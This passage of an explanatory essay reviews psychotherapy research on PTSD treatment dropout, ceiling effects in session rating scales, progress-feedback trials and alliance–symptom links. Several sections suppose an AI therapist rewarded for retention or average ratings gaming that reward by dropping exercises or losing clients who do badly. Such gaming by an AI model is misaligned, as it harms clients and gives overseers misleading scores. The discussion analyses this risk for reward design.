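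In the session about the sister, a program rewarded only for validation would have said "Most people would be hurt by that" and never asked about Saturday, while one rewarded only for challenge would have kept the joke and left out the sympathy that made it bearable. Rewarding a fixed mixture wouldn't work either, because the right proportion changes with the client and the moment. According to Psychiatric Times, therapists treating people with addictions use more validation in the first several sessions, to build rapport, and put less emphasis on immediate change.

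A better target might be how well a whole session follows DBT's principles. In the 2015 trial, trained coders rated hundreds of sessions on a scale of adherence to DBT, and their ratings agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the evidence that adherence improves outcomes is weak. Dimeff and Linehan report that patients whose therapists kept to the manual had more drug-free urine tests, but the comparison was between groups of four and three. They attribute the finding to the 2002 trial, whereas Kwon attributes it to the earlier one with 28 women. Therapists may also find it easier to follow the manual with patients who are already doing well.

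## Dropout in trials and routine treatment of trauma

Linehan's small 2002 trial suggested that a gentler treatment can keep more clients in therapy without helping them more. PTSD treatments also range from gentle to demanding, and researchers have counted dropouts among many thousands of people who tried them.

### Three treatments for PTSD

In prolonged exposure, clients recount the traumatic event aloud in detail, listen to a recording of their account every day, and approach safe situations they have been avoiding. They stay in each situation until their distress has fallen by half.

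Cognitive processing therapy focuses on beliefs about the trauma, such as "It was my fault". Clients learn to question these beliefs in conversation and on daily worksheets. In some versions, they also write an account of the event and read it to the therapist.

Present-centered therapy helps clients with their current problems without working on the traumatic memory. It relies on a supportive relationship and other elements that most therapies share. Researchers designed it as a comparison treatment for trials, but it worked well enough that some now consider it a treatment in its own right.

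### How many people leave

A 2025 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Penix-Smith and Joshua Swift of Idaho State University combined 181 articles on dropout from PTSD treatment among 124,092 military personnel and veterans. HealthDay's *One in Four Military Personnel Drop Out of PTSD Treatments* (2025) gives the overall dropout rate as 25.6%. The rate was 40.1% for weekly cognitive processing therapy, 34.7% for prolonged exposure and 16.1% for present-centered therapy.

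Those figures probably exaggerate the difference between the therapies, because they come partly from different studies. The International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies' *Dropout from PTSD Treatment in Military Samples*, a summary of an earlier review, reports that treatments within the same study tended to have similar dropout rates. The gap is smaller when researchers randomly assign people to treatments within one trial. Cochrane's 2019 review, *Present-centered therapy (PCT) for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults*, found that dropout was 14 percentage points lower in present-centered therapy than in trauma-focused therapies, which include prolonged exposure and cognitive processing therapy.

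Two analyses disagree on whether civilians drop out of trauma therapy trials less often than military personnel and veterans. Wright, Karyotaki and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of study dropout in cognitive-behavioural therapy with a trauma focus*, analysed individual records for 823 people from 25 trials and found that 23% of civilians dropped out, compared with 42% of military personnel and veterans. Lewis, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout from psychological therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in adults*, pooled 115 trials and found dropout of 18% for therapies with a trauma focus and 14% for those without. They counted dropouts in the same way as Wright and colleagues but found no higher rate in military trials. The results may differ because of which trials were included, since Wright and colleagues could get data from fewer than a third of eligible trials.

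Dropout varies even more across routine clinics. In *Dropout From Trauma-Focused Treatment for PTSD in a Naturalistic Setting*, Semmlinger, Takano and colleagues followed 195 adults at three outpatient centers, and only 15% dropped out. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy to adapt cognitive processing therapy (CPT MOST)* reports that 60–70% of those who start cognitive processing therapy in clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs leave before the eighth session.

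Part of the variation in dropout rates comes from how dropout is defined. Lewis and colleagues cite a study that compared four definitions and got rates from 17.6% to 53.1%. Longer treatments also give people more weeks in which to leave. *Effect of Written Exposure Therapy vs Cognitive Processing Therapy* reports a trial in which service members either wrote about their trauma over a few sessions or had cognitive processing therapy, which took more than twice as many. Dropout was 23.5% with writing and 45.2% with cognitive processing therapy, but when the researchers counted anyone who had attended five sessions as a completer, it was about 24% for each. The writing treatment was also no worse at reducing symptoms, so a therapy can deal directly with trauma without most clients dropping out.

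### A trial with 916 veterans

In *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, Schnurr, Chard and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned veterans at 17 medical centers to one of the two treatments. Interviewers who did not know which treatment a veteran had received rated PTSD severity on a scale from 0 to 80.

| | Prolonged exposure (455 people) | Cognitive processing therapy (461 people) |
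|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 55.8% | 46.6% |
| Average number of sessions attended | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Severity before treatment | 39.9 | 40.3 |
| Severity right after treatment | 24.3 | 27.2 |
| Severity six months later | 24.8 | 26.9 |
| Improved by at least 10 points right after treatment | 73.0% | 60.1% |

More veterans dropped out of prolonged exposure, but it still had slightly better results. Averaged across the three assessments after treatment, its advantage was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.3), or d = 0.17. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a d of 0.25 because they thought anything smaller would make no practical difference to patients. Despite the differences in dropout and symptoms, average satisfaction with treatment was the same in both groups, at 1.5 on a four-point scale where 1 is best.

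The dropout rates are high partly because the definition of dropout was strict. Veterans whose symptoms had nearly gone could finish at the tenth or eleventh session, and 12.1% of the prolonged exposure group and 4.8% of the other group did. But a veteran who felt well after seven sessions and stopped coming counted as a dropout.

Many dropouts had improved. Of the 455 people in the prolonged exposure group, 332 improved by at least 10 points and 254 dropped out. Those numbers add up to 586, so at least 131 people, about half of the dropouts, must have done both. The same calculation for cognitive processing therapy gives at least 31 of 215 dropouts. These minimums are partly estimates, because the researchers had to fill in missing outcomes for 28% of the veterans.

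### Counting the people who leave

Schnurr and colleagues used intention-to-treat analysis, which counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who left after one session or never came. A completer analysis counts only those who finished. If people tend to leave a treatment when it isn't helping, a completer analysis makes that treatment look better than it is. It also loses the main benefit of random assignment, since the people who finish one treatment may differ from those who finish the other.

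Intention-to-treat analysis requires outcomes for people who dropped out of treatment, who can be hard to reach. Schnurr and colleagues tried to interview everyone and succeeded with about 72%. For the rest they used multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values, based on data from that person and others, and then combines the results. If the people they couldn't reach did worse than similar people who stayed in touch, the estimates would be too favorable. The researchers repeated the analysis without assuming that the two groups were alike, and the advantage of prolonged exposure fell only slightly, from 2.4 points to 2.2.

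Results can depend on whether the analysis includes people who dropped out. *Evidence-based treatment for adult women with child abuse-related Complex PTSD* (Dorrepaal, Thomaes and colleagues, 2014) reviewed seven trials with women who had been abused as children. Treatments that included exposure had larger effects, especially among completers. Only four of the trials had participants who also had lasting problems with emotions and relationships. In those trials, training in managing emotions led to less dropout and better recovery rates than exposure did, especially when the analysis included everyone.

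### When the gentler therapy wins

A clinic choosing between a demanding therapy and a gentle one can compare their average benefits:

average benefit = (share who stay × their benefit) + (share who leave × their benefit)

Suppose that people who complete the demanding therapy improve by 20 points and those who leave it improve by 5. In the gentle therapy, those who stay improve by 15 points and those who leave by 5. These benefits are invented for illustration. If 16% leave the gentle therapy, about the military rate for present-centered therapy, its average benefit is:

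(0.84 × 15) + (0.16 × 5) = 13.4 points

If a share *d* leaves the demanding therapy, its average is 20 × (1 − *d*) + 5 × *d*, or 20 − 15*d*. This equals the gentle therapy's average of 13.4 when *d* is 0.44, so the gentle therapy has the higher average if more than 44% of people leave the demanding one. At 40% dropout, the demanding therapy is still slightly ahead with 14 points, but at 55.8% it falls to 11.6. An analysis of completers alone would show 20 points for the demanding therapy and 15 for the gentle one, whatever the dropout rate.

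The break-even point depends heavily on how much people gain before they leave the demanding therapy, which trials seldom report.

| Improvement in those who leave the demanding therapy (illustrative) | Dropout rate above which the gentle therapy wins |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 33% |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 10 points | 66% |

The veterans' results suggest that the last row may be closer to the truth than the first, at least for prolonged exposure.

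In trials that randomly assigned people to trauma-focused or present-centered therapy, those given present-centered therapy had worse PTSD right after treatment, by 6.8 points on a clinician's interview (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.8), according to Cochrane. Because that interval includes the 10-point difference the reviewers had decided would matter, they could not conclude that present-centered therapy was as good. The gap was 1.6 points six months later and 1.2 points after a year, and either could be due to chance. A broader analysis that included trials with other measures still found a small difference after a year (0.17 standard deviations). Researchers had designed all of these trials mainly to test trauma-focused therapy, which may have put present-centered therapy at a disadvantage.

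*Efficacy of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety-Related Disorders* reports similar results. In seven PTSD trials that compared cognitive behavioral therapy with present-centered therapy or another psychological placebo, 21% of people dropped out of cognitive behavioral therapy and 15% dropped out of the comparison treatments, but cognitive behavioral therapy reduced symptoms slightly more (g = 0.14). The demanding treatments have thus kept a small advantage in trials despite higher dropout, but they might not keep it in a clinic where two-thirds of clients leave early.

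The formula can't show what a clinic would gain by persuading more people to stay, because those who stay may be the ones the treatment suits. *The role of dosage and intensity in trauma-focused treatments*, by Leithner, Schreyer and colleagues, includes 73 trials, and in two of them Peck and colleagues added financial incentives to prolonged exposure. In one, completion rose from 20% to 90%, but the advantage over usual care was about the same with incentives (g = 0.45) as without them (g = 0.52). In the other, completion rose from 29% to 89%, and only the group with incentives did better than usual care. Each group had only 10 to 18 people, so the two trials can't settle whether persuading more people to stay improves outcomes.

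### Why people leave

Researchers rarely ask people why they left a trial of trauma-focused treatment, though many therapists assume that the treatment upset them too much. *Psychosocial interventions for survivors of rape and sexual assault experienced during adulthood*, a review, describes a trial in which researchers tried to find out. They could not reach 12 of the 13 people who left treatment, and the other had scheduling problems. In a small study of prolonged exposure, *Pre-treatment amygdala activation and habituation predict symptom change in post-traumatic stress disorder*, eight of 24 participants left. Two were too busy, one went on a military deployment, and five no longer wanted the treatment, which could mean that they found it unbearable, useless or no longer necessary.

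Distress drives some people out of treatment. Lewis and colleagues cite a trial of a treatment for nightmares in which all four people who actively withdrew had experienced more negative imagery. *Peer support during in vivo exposure homework to reverse attrition* (Hernandez-Tejada, Muzzy and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of people who had dropped out of prolonged exposure. About half said they would have been more likely to finish if someone who had completed the treatment had helped them with the exposure homework. The homework was probably an obstacle for them, but they might have overcome it with company. However, temporary worsening does not seem to make people more likely to leave.

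Others leave because they feel better, as the figures from the veterans' trial suggest. Leithner and colleagues cite a study in which the median effective dose of prolonged exposure was only four sessions. Wright and colleagues report that people who dropped out had attended about five sessions on average, roughly a third of those offered, but doubt that so few would usually be enough. Outside trauma treatment, *Patient outcomes and session dose in a randomized controlled trial*, on a therapy for sleep problems, found no relation between dropping out and meaningful improvement. Early recovery probably explains some dropout, but nobody knows how much.

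Wright and colleagues found that neither the total severity of PTSD nor the severity of avoidance predicted dropout, although people with more severe PTSD might be expected to leave more often if distress were the main cause. Gender, marital status and medication did not predict dropout either. In their main analysis, only military service and age did. Military personnel and veterans had 2.37 times the risk of civilians, and each additional year of age lowered the risk by about 2%, or about 18% over ten years. Younger adults may have more trouble fitting therapy around work, study and childcare. Semmlinger and colleagues also found more dropout among younger patients, and less among those who lived with their parents than among those who lived alone.

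This is weak evidence against the role of distress, because the analysis had little statistical power to detect an effect of severity, and severity before treatment is not the same as distress during it. A much larger study, *Predictors of Dropout From Residential Treatment for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, did find that veterans with worse symptoms at admission were more likely to drop out. Of the 3,965 veterans it followed, 27.5% did not finish. Travel and childcare are less likely to interfere day to day in residential programs, so perhaps severity matters more once such practical obstacles are removed.

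### Sessions closer together

Massed treatment, which packs the usual sessions into a few weeks or even days, provides another test of whether distress is the main reason clients drop out. If it were, dropout should be higher in massed treatment, because clients who have exposure five days a week get little rest from it.

Fewer people drop out of massed treatment than standard treatment. Leithner and colleagues combined four trials that randomly assigned people to massed or standard schedules. The odds of completing treatment were lower on the standard schedule (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.97). In the largest trial, with 110 people in each group, 86% completed ten sessions of prolonged exposure at about seven and a half hours a week, compared with 76% at about two hours a week. In another trial of prolonged exposure, 91% completed the massed schedule and 75% the standard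 one. In the remaining two trials, the schedule made almost no difference to completion.

A shorter course leaves less time for a new job or a sick child to interrupt it, and clients have fewer days between sessions to dread the next one and decide not to come. The trials can't separate these explanations. They also included only people willing to accept either schedule, and many people with jobs could not attend every day. Symptoms fell by about the same amount on both schedules, even though more clients completed the shorter one.

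### Retention as a reward

An automated therapist rewarded for keeping its clients could learn useful habits, such as explaining an exercise before it starts, offering company during homework, or fitting sessions around a client's working week. Omitting the exercises would also raise its reward, because fewer people quit present-centered therapy than trauma-focused therapy. In the veterans' trial, this reward would have favored cognitive processing therapy, which had nine percentage points higher retention than prolonged exposure, although the veterans given prolonged exposure improved slightly more.

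The effect would depend on how the developer defined retention. If the program were rewarded for each session attended, it would get the most reward from clients who never finished and less from someone who recovered after six sessions and left. A reward for completing the planned course would favor short plans. A short plan would have served clients well in the trial of written exposure, where the shorter treatment was as effective. But the same reward would favor a single pleasant session that helped nobody, because even more clients would complete it.

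A reward based on symptoms weeks later avoids these problems only if it includes the people who left. If the program receives a score only when a client fills in the week-twelve questionnaire, its training becomes a completer analysis, and it can raise its average by losing clients who are doing badly. In the illustration above, a demanding program that lost 40% of its clients would be credited with 20 points of improvement when the true average was 14. (England's official recovery rate similarly leaves out people who attend only one treatment session.) The developer would have to contact people who had stopped using the program and decide in advance how to score those who did not reply. Using their last known score would keep them in the average, but it is a crude method because it assumes that nothing changed after they left.

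## Tests of session rating scales

Therapists could use low ratings to identify clients who are thinking of quitting, but they would miss many of them, because most clients give high ratings even to therapists they later leave.

### Scores near the top

Meier and Feeley (2021), in *Ceiling Effects Indicate a Possible Threshold Structure for Working Alliance*, measured ceiling effects by how many standard deviations the average score lies below the maximum. The gap is about three standard deviations in a bell curve, and they counted a gap of two or less as a ceiling effect. They calculated 92 estimates from 37 studies with 6,439 participants. Moderate to large ceiling effects appeared on several alliance questionnaires and in groups that differed in age, gender and ethnicity. One sample included 2,990 clients who completed the Session Rating Scale (SRS) at seven sessions. Their scores were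 bunched near the maximum from the start, and slightly more so as therapy went on.

The two-deviation rule is rough because a five-point scale can fail it even when answers are spread evenly around the middle. The share of perfect scores is easier to interpret. Mahon, Minami and Brown, in *The psychometric properties and treatment outcomes associated with two measures*, analyzed records from 147,399 adults in ordinary treatment who rated the alliance on three items. On one version of the form, more than 70% of clients gave a perfect score the first time they completed it. Alliance scores accounted for at most 2% of the variation in how much clients improved, compared with about 8% in the meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues.

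Some groups give lower ratings. In *First-Session Therapeutic Relationship and Outcome in High Risk Adolescents*, 92 young people in group therapy rated their first session an average of 26.5 out of 40 on a child version of the SRS.

### What is left to tell sessions apart

The table shows an invented but plausible set of 100 SRS scores, each from a different client.

| Score | Number of sessions | Points short of 40, added up |
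|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 38 | 25 | 50 |
| 36 | 15 | 60 |
| 32 | 10 | 80 |
| 26 | 7 | 98 |
| 18 | 3 | 66 |

The average score is 36.5 and the standard deviation is 5.05, so the average is only 0.7 standard deviations below the maximum. Two sessions picked at random have a 25% chance of having identical scores and a 53% chance of having scores no more than two points apart.

Two points is too small a difference to trust. A scale's reliability, from 0 to 1, indicates how free its scores are from random error, and the typical error in one score is:

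typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

*Feedback-informed treatment in emergency psychiatry; a randomised controlled trial* (Van Oenen, Schipper and colleagues, 2016) reports SRS reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.90. With a standard deviation of 5.05, the typical error in a score is 1.6 to 2.3 points, and the error in the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as large. More than half of the comparisons therefore show differences too small to distinguish from measurement error.

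The ceiling also hides improvement. If every session improved by the equivalent of two points, the 40 clients who had already given full marks could not record it, and the average would rise by only 1.2 points. Most of the room for a higher average is among the 20 least satisfied clients, who account for 244 of the 354 missing points, or 69%.

### Inflated scores or a good-enough alliance

Clients who give high scores may be overstating how well therapy is going, or the scores may be accurate, because an alliance only has to be good enough. In exposure therapy, for example, a client who trusts the therapist enough to touch a door handle and not wash may gain nothing from trusting them more. Meier and Feeley suggest that many clients cross a threshold early in therapy, after which they regard the relationship as established.

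Meier (2022), in *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, looked for evidence in individual answers. The data came from a trial of drug treatment for people on parole in six American cities. About three months in, 316 parolees rated their counselor on seven statements, such as "My work with my counselor is important to me", and then rated their parole officer on the same seven. 44% gave the same answer to every statement about the counselor and 47% to every statement about the officer, usually 4 or 5 out of 5. Only 10% gave uniform answers on a scale about their drug problems, and 17% on a scale about their moods.

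Meier argues that careless people would have chosen low numbers as often as high ones, and that people who generally try to look good would have done so on every scale. Meier concludes that clients probably judge the relationship as a whole rather than weighing tasks, goals and bond separately.

That argument counts against a general habit of pleasing people, but not against politeness toward a particular person. A parolee has an obvious reason to praise a parole officer, but no similar reason to give identical answers about having a hot temper and feeling sad. The mood and drug scales also had more items, which makes uniform answers less likely. The officers, who had power over their clients' freedom, scored almost as well as the counselors (26.9 versus 27.1 out of 35). They may have earned those ratings, but Meier acknowledges that some parolees may have doubted that their answers were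 confidential.

The ratings were still somewhat informative. Meier cites an earlier analysis of the same trial in which parolees who gave higher ratings later had less drug use, fewer arrests and fewer days in jail.

A content client and one hiding a complaint can both give a perfect score. More scores alone can't distinguish them, but asking clients what they meant might. Watson-Gaze (2017) interviewed therapy clients who had just completed a version of the Working Alliance Inventory and noted that researchers knew relatively little about how clients understand such scales.

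### Politeness, fear and the therapist in the room

A demand effect is a change in people's answers caused by what they think the person asking wants. SRS scores seem especially open to it, because clients often complete the form in front of the therapist they are rating. *Systematic Client Feedback in Youth Mental Health and Addiction Care* notes that many clients find it hard to criticize a therapist and may conceal their dissatisfaction. Clients may also fear losing their place in treatment or hurting a therapist they will see again next week.

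Robert Reese and colleagues tested the therapist's influence on scores in a 2013 experiment. They randomly assigned about 100 counseling clients to complete the SRS in one of three ways. Some filled it in with the therapist present and discussed it immediately. Others filled it in alone, and the therapist discussed it with them at the next session. The rest filled it in alone, knowing the therapist would not see it. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, and clients who generally tried to make a good impression did not give higher scores.

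This is the most direct evidence against the politeness explanation, and it suggests that sending the therapist out of the room won't by itself remove the ceiling effect. But with about 34 clients in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. Its clients also had less to fear from answering honestly than people on parole do.

Research on health questionnaires has produced similar results. *Truth and dare* used data from three trials to compare patients whose clinicians saw their answers with patients whose clinicians did not. In one trial, the two groups gave similar answers about pain, fatigue and emotional functioning. The only clear difference was that patients reported more shortness of breath when a clinician would see the answer. Patients may still be less honest about sessions than about symptoms, because reporting breathlessness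 can get them help, while telling a therapist "you didn't understand me" is a criticism.

### Blank forms and falling scores

Averages also leave out clients who don't answer. Mahon, Brown and Simon (2021), in *The Relationship Between Session-to-Session Change on a Therapeutic Alliance Measure and Outcome*, studied clients who finished treatment within five sessions. Those who left the alliance items blank at the second or third session had improved less by then than those who answered. The pattern was similar at the fourth and fifth sessions but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because fewer clients remained.

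Suppose that 80 clients return the form with an average of 37, and that the other 20 would have given 30. The clinic records 37, but the true average is 35.6. It could raise the recorded average further by making the form easier for unhappy clients to skip. (A blank form does not always come from an unhappy client, since a therapist may have forgotten to hand it out.)

Clinics in the database that Mahon and colleagues used ask clients to rate each session at the start of the next one, because therapists are more likely to collect ratings that way. This means that a client who quits therapy after a bad session never rates it.

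Changes in a client's ratings may be more informative about improvement than the average rating. Among the 1,875 clients who completed five sessions, improvement correlated weakly with both the average alliance score (.05) and change in that score (.13). Clients who gave perfect scores at every session did not have the best outcomes.

The larger study by Mahon, Minami and Brown sorted clients by whether their ratings had risen, fallen or stayed the same. On the form where perfect scores were most common, 63% of clients had not changed, 26% had risen and fewer than 11% had fallen. Clients whose ratings fell improved less, and in some groups those whose ratings rose had effect sizes up to 50% larger. The size of the fall mattered little, and even a one-point drop on a 12-point scale was associated with a significantly worse outcome.

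If clients soften their criticism, a one-point drop could reflect a serious complaint. The threshold explanation also fits this result if losing a perfect score means the client no longer feels secure in the relationship. But clients may mark the therapist down because they aren't getting better, and researchers need to follow the order of events to tell whether the lower rating or the lack of improvement came first. Two of the study's three authors are associated with the firm that supports the database and promotes the value of tracking such changes to clinics.

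### Deep sessions and smooth sessions

The Session Evaluation Questionnaire, by the psychologist William Stiles and colleagues, scores depth and smoothness separately, so a client can rate the same session as both valuable and tense. In a single overall rating, those two opinions would partly cancel out.

In *Session Reactions Scale-3*, Řiháček, Elliott and colleagues present a newer questionnaire on specific reactions to a session. They used clients' descriptions from earlier interviews to write 18 items on helpful reactions, such as realizing something new, and 14 on hindering ones, such as feeling misunderstood. In an online test with 242 people in therapy, helpful and hindering reactions were almost unrelated (r = −.08), so a session could score high on both.

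People who had been more emotionally involved in the session also reported more helpful reactions (r = .50) and somewhat more hindering ones (r = .28). Productive discomfort might produce this pattern in client ratings. However, the measure of emotional involvement was unreliable in this sample, and the researchers had to discard most of the 1,759 responses, many of them because they were rushed or careless.

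Clients can value an uncomfortable session, but they tend to value comfortable ones more. In the same sample, people who reported more helpful reactions tended to rate the session as smoother. On a 15-item version tested with another 265 people, helpful and hindering reactions had a clearer negative correlation (r = −.52).

Scores on the shorter version also bunch together. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.34 for feeling worse and 1.73 for feeling uncomfortable. Řiháček and colleagues found no severe floor or ceiling effects, but the average for feeling worse is only 0.4 standard deviations above the lowest possible answer. Clients spread their answers more evenly when asked whether they had realized something new (average 3.12).

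The wording of a form can make a large difference to its scores. In the Mahon study, more than 70% of clients gave perfect scores on a form that included "I felt my counselor understood me", compared with just over 40% on a form with items such as "I understand and agree with my treatment plan". This may be partly because clients can criticize a plan without criticizing a person. Different clinics may also have used the two forms, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

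*Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?*, the study of client–therapist pairs in the Philippines, reports both alliance scores and ratings of session quality from the same clients. About 83% of the variation in alliance scores was between clients, so a score depended mostly on who was rating. For session quality the figure was 12%, and the average rating was 2.96 out of 5. Ratings of session quality therefore seem to reflect more of what changes from week to week, although some of that variation will be random error.

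A more informative rating of a session is not necessarily a better measure of recovery. Řiháček and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which scores on Stiles's questionnaire were unrelated to improvement, and say that an earlier version of their own scale did not track weekly changes in symptoms. Studies of whether session reactions predict the final outcome have had mixed results.

### Trials of giving ratings to therapists

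Despite these weaknesses, randomized trials suggest that collecting clients' answers and showing them to therapists can improve treatment. Researchers call this progress feedback. The two most studied systems are the Partners for Change Outcome Management System (PCOMS) and one based on the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45).

In PCOMS, clients discuss their scores on the Outcome Rating Scale and the SRS with the therapist at every session. The OQ-45 system relies mainly on symptoms and daily functioning. According to Lambert's *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, clients answer 45 questions before each session, which give a total score between 0 and 180. Software uses the scores to predict whether the client is likely to leave treatment worse off and, if so, alerts the therapist that the client is "not on track". The client then answers 40 more questions about the alliance, motivation, social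 support and life events. If the client gives a low score to "My therapist seems glad to see me", for example, the therapist might greet them more warmly.

Therapists need the alerts because they are poor at spotting failure. Lambert describes a study in which 40 therapists predicted which of 550 clients would end treatment worse than they began. The researchers had told them to expect about 8%. The therapists named three clients and were right about one, but 40 deteriorated. A statistical method using OQ-45 scores had identified 36 of the 40. That figure leaves out any clients the method wrongly flagged, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system.

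*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven meta-analyses of feedback. The table gives the results of six as d or g, where a higher number means more improvement with feedback.

| Feedback systems covered | Studies | All clients | Clients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system | 58 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Any system, primary care | 39 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
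| OQ-45 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| OQ-45 and PCOMS | 12 | 0.07 (could be due to chance) | 0.22 |
| PCOMS, larger analysis | 18 | 0.27 | 0.21 (could be due to chance) |
| PCOMS, smaller analysis | 13 | 0.13 | Not reported |

The first row comes from *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), which combined results for 21,699 patients. Barkham, de Jong and colleagues note that 49 of its 58 studies were randomized trials. An effect of 0.15 means the average client whose therapist received feedback did better than about 56% of clients whose therapist did not. Feedback also slightly reduced dropout (odds ratio 1.19 in its favor, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.38). The benefits are small, but the questionnaires take only minutes to complete.

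Feedback should help most when it shows therapists a problem they had not noticed, because a therapist who learns that a client is doing well has no reason to change anything. Several analyses found larger effects for clients who are not on track, with effect sizes of 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists also get tools for working out what is wrong. In the largest analysis, however, the effect of feedback differed very little between these clients and everyone else.

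### When feedback doesn't help

Van Oenen and colleagues tested PCOMS with patients in crisis at a psychiatric emergency center in Amsterdam. Many were at risk of suicide or had recently lost the people they relied on. After six weeks, patients whose therapists used PCOMS had improved less than those receiving usual care (effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.56). After three months, the groups no longer differed significantly. Many patients had left or had no scores by then, but the six-week results still favored usual care when the missing data were handled in other ways.

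De Jong, Douglas and colleagues cite other studies that found no benefit, and sometimes possible harm, in people with severe mood disorders or in hospital for personality disorders. An alert may demoralize people if nobody knows what to do about it. Weak results may also come from poor use of the system. In one trial, a third of clinicians never opened a feedback report.

A system can also look more effective than it is if the trial measures improvement with the same questionnaire that clients and therapists discuss every week. Østergård and Hougaard (2020), in *The evidence for the partners for change outcome management system is insufficient*, argue that clients may give better scores on the Outcome Rating Scale because they want to please, and that trials should use a separate measure. Duncan and Sparks (2022), in *When meta-analysis continues to mislead*, reply that the evidence does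 not support this explanation, and that the critics' meta-analysis included six badly confounded studies. Duncan helped develop the scale. Using a separate measure would do more to settle the dispute than further replies. Pejtersen, Viinholt and Hansen, in *Feedback-informed treatment*, included only some trials when estimating the effect on well-being. Their estimate is the 0.13 in the table, and its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

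Even the favorable trials don't show that session ratings improve therapy. PCOMS combines the SRS with a measure of how clients' lives are going, and either could have caused the benefit. In the OQ-45 system, clients rate the alliance only when they are already predicted to do badly. The evidence is better for tracking clients' progress than for asking them to score a session.

### Starting a conversation or chasing a score

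A low rating helps a therapist find out what went wrong. In the Amsterdam trial, therapists asked dissatisfied patients for their reasons, and even when the total was above 36, they asked how the session could have been better. Suppose a client gives 39 out of 40 and says, "We never got to my sister." The therapist then knows what to do next week, even though the missing point is barely measurable.

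*How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (Center for Psychotherapy Research, 2025), a summary of 47 qualitative studies, concludes that the benefits of measurement depend on how carefully therapists work it into the session. Mahon, Brown and Simon advise therapists to invite honest criticism from the first session and not to assume that a perfect score means all is well.

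If the therapist's pay depended on the score, asking the same question could reduce that pay, because it might remind the client of a complaint before they fill in the form. De Jong, Douglas and colleagues warn against misusing feedback data in performance evaluation. The trials tested ratings as information for therapists, so their results do not support using ratings as a target.

An AI therapist rewarded for its average SRS score would have a similar incentive. In the invented distribution above, it could gain most by changing what it did with the 20 least satisfied clients. It might find that one of them had never understood the purpose of an exercise, and explain that purpose. It might also stop suggesting exercises to any of them. If both approaches raised the scores equally, the reward would not favor the better one.

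A developer could instead let the program read each rating and ask about it, but leave the rating out of the program's reward. The program could then ask a client who is about to leave, "What was the worst part of today?" without risking a lower reward. A blank form or a one-point drop could prompt a human clinician to review the case.

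## Session-by-session studies of the alliance and symptoms

Clients who rate the alliance highly tend to recover more than clients who don't. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of .278 across 295 studies, which is modest (about 8% of shared variation) but consistent. Only 2% of the results ran in the opposite direction, and 23 studies of therapy over the internet gave almost the same correlation (.275). Unless the alliance causes some of the recovery, a developer can't conclude from these results that an AI therapist with higher alliance ratings would have healthier clients. Most studies of this kind can't test for causation because they take one rating per client and compare clients with each other.

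### Four explanations for the correlation

One explanation is that a good alliance helps people recover. A client who trusts the therapist and sees the point of a frightening task is more likely to attempt it. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Strappini, Socci and colleagues, 2022) describes three analyses that fit this account, each with 28 to 37 patients. In all three, adherence to treatment explained the link between alliance and outcome.

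Symptom improvement may also strengthen the alliance. A client whose panic attacks have stopped has good reason to think well of the therapist. Some alliance questionnaires also include items about recovery. Grass, Rosner and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic alliance during trauma focused treatment in adolescent and young adult patients*, used one with the statement "I feel better lately", so feeling better directly raises the alliance score.

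Alternatively, some clients may both bond easily and recover easily. *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) reports on a depression trial in which 100 patients completed an alliance measure twice before meeting their therapist. The change between those two scores predicted how the alliance developed and how far symptoms fell, even after the researchers allowed for patients' expectations and earlier experience of treatment. The therapist can't have caused that change. Rumination, or dwelling on the past, might also affect both the alliance and symptoms. *The Relationship Between Working Alliance and Symptom Improvement in Cognitive Therapy* (Beierl, Murray and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier study in which people with PTSD who ruminated more had weaker alliances and poorer outcomes.

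Some therapists may be better at both forming alliances and treating people, but the evidence conflicts. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists' average alliances mattered more for outcomes than differences in alliance among one therapist's patients. However, in *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, therapists whose clients generally reported strong alliances were no more likely to have clients who did well.

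### Comparing clients with themselves

Researchers can narrow down the explanations by measuring both alliance and symptoms at many sessions. A cross-lagged model tests whether each measure predicts the other at a later time. To isolate within-person effects, researchers first subtract each client's own average from every score. A client who usually gives 36 on the Session Rating Scale and gives 38 today then has an alliance score of +2. Clients usually report symptoms at the start of a session and rate the alliance at the end, which leads to two equations:

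next session's symptoms = *a* × this session's symptoms + *b* × this session's alliance + error

this session's alliance = *c* × last session's alliance + *d* × this session's symptoms + error

The numbers *a* and *c* measure how far a good or bad spell carries over to the next session. If the alliance helps, *b* should be negative, because clients should have fewer symptoms than usual for them in the week after a session with a better alliance than usual. Improvement may also raise the alliance, in which case *d* should be negative too.

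The table gives invented scores for three clients, with each alliance rating paired with the GAD-7 score a week later.

| Client | Alliance in four sessions (0 to 40) | GAD-7 one week after each session |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 39, 39, 37, 37 | 6, 4, 6, 4 |
| Ben | 35, 35, 33, 33 | 11, 9, 11, 9 |
| Cara | 31, 31, 29, 29 | 16, 14, 16, 14 |

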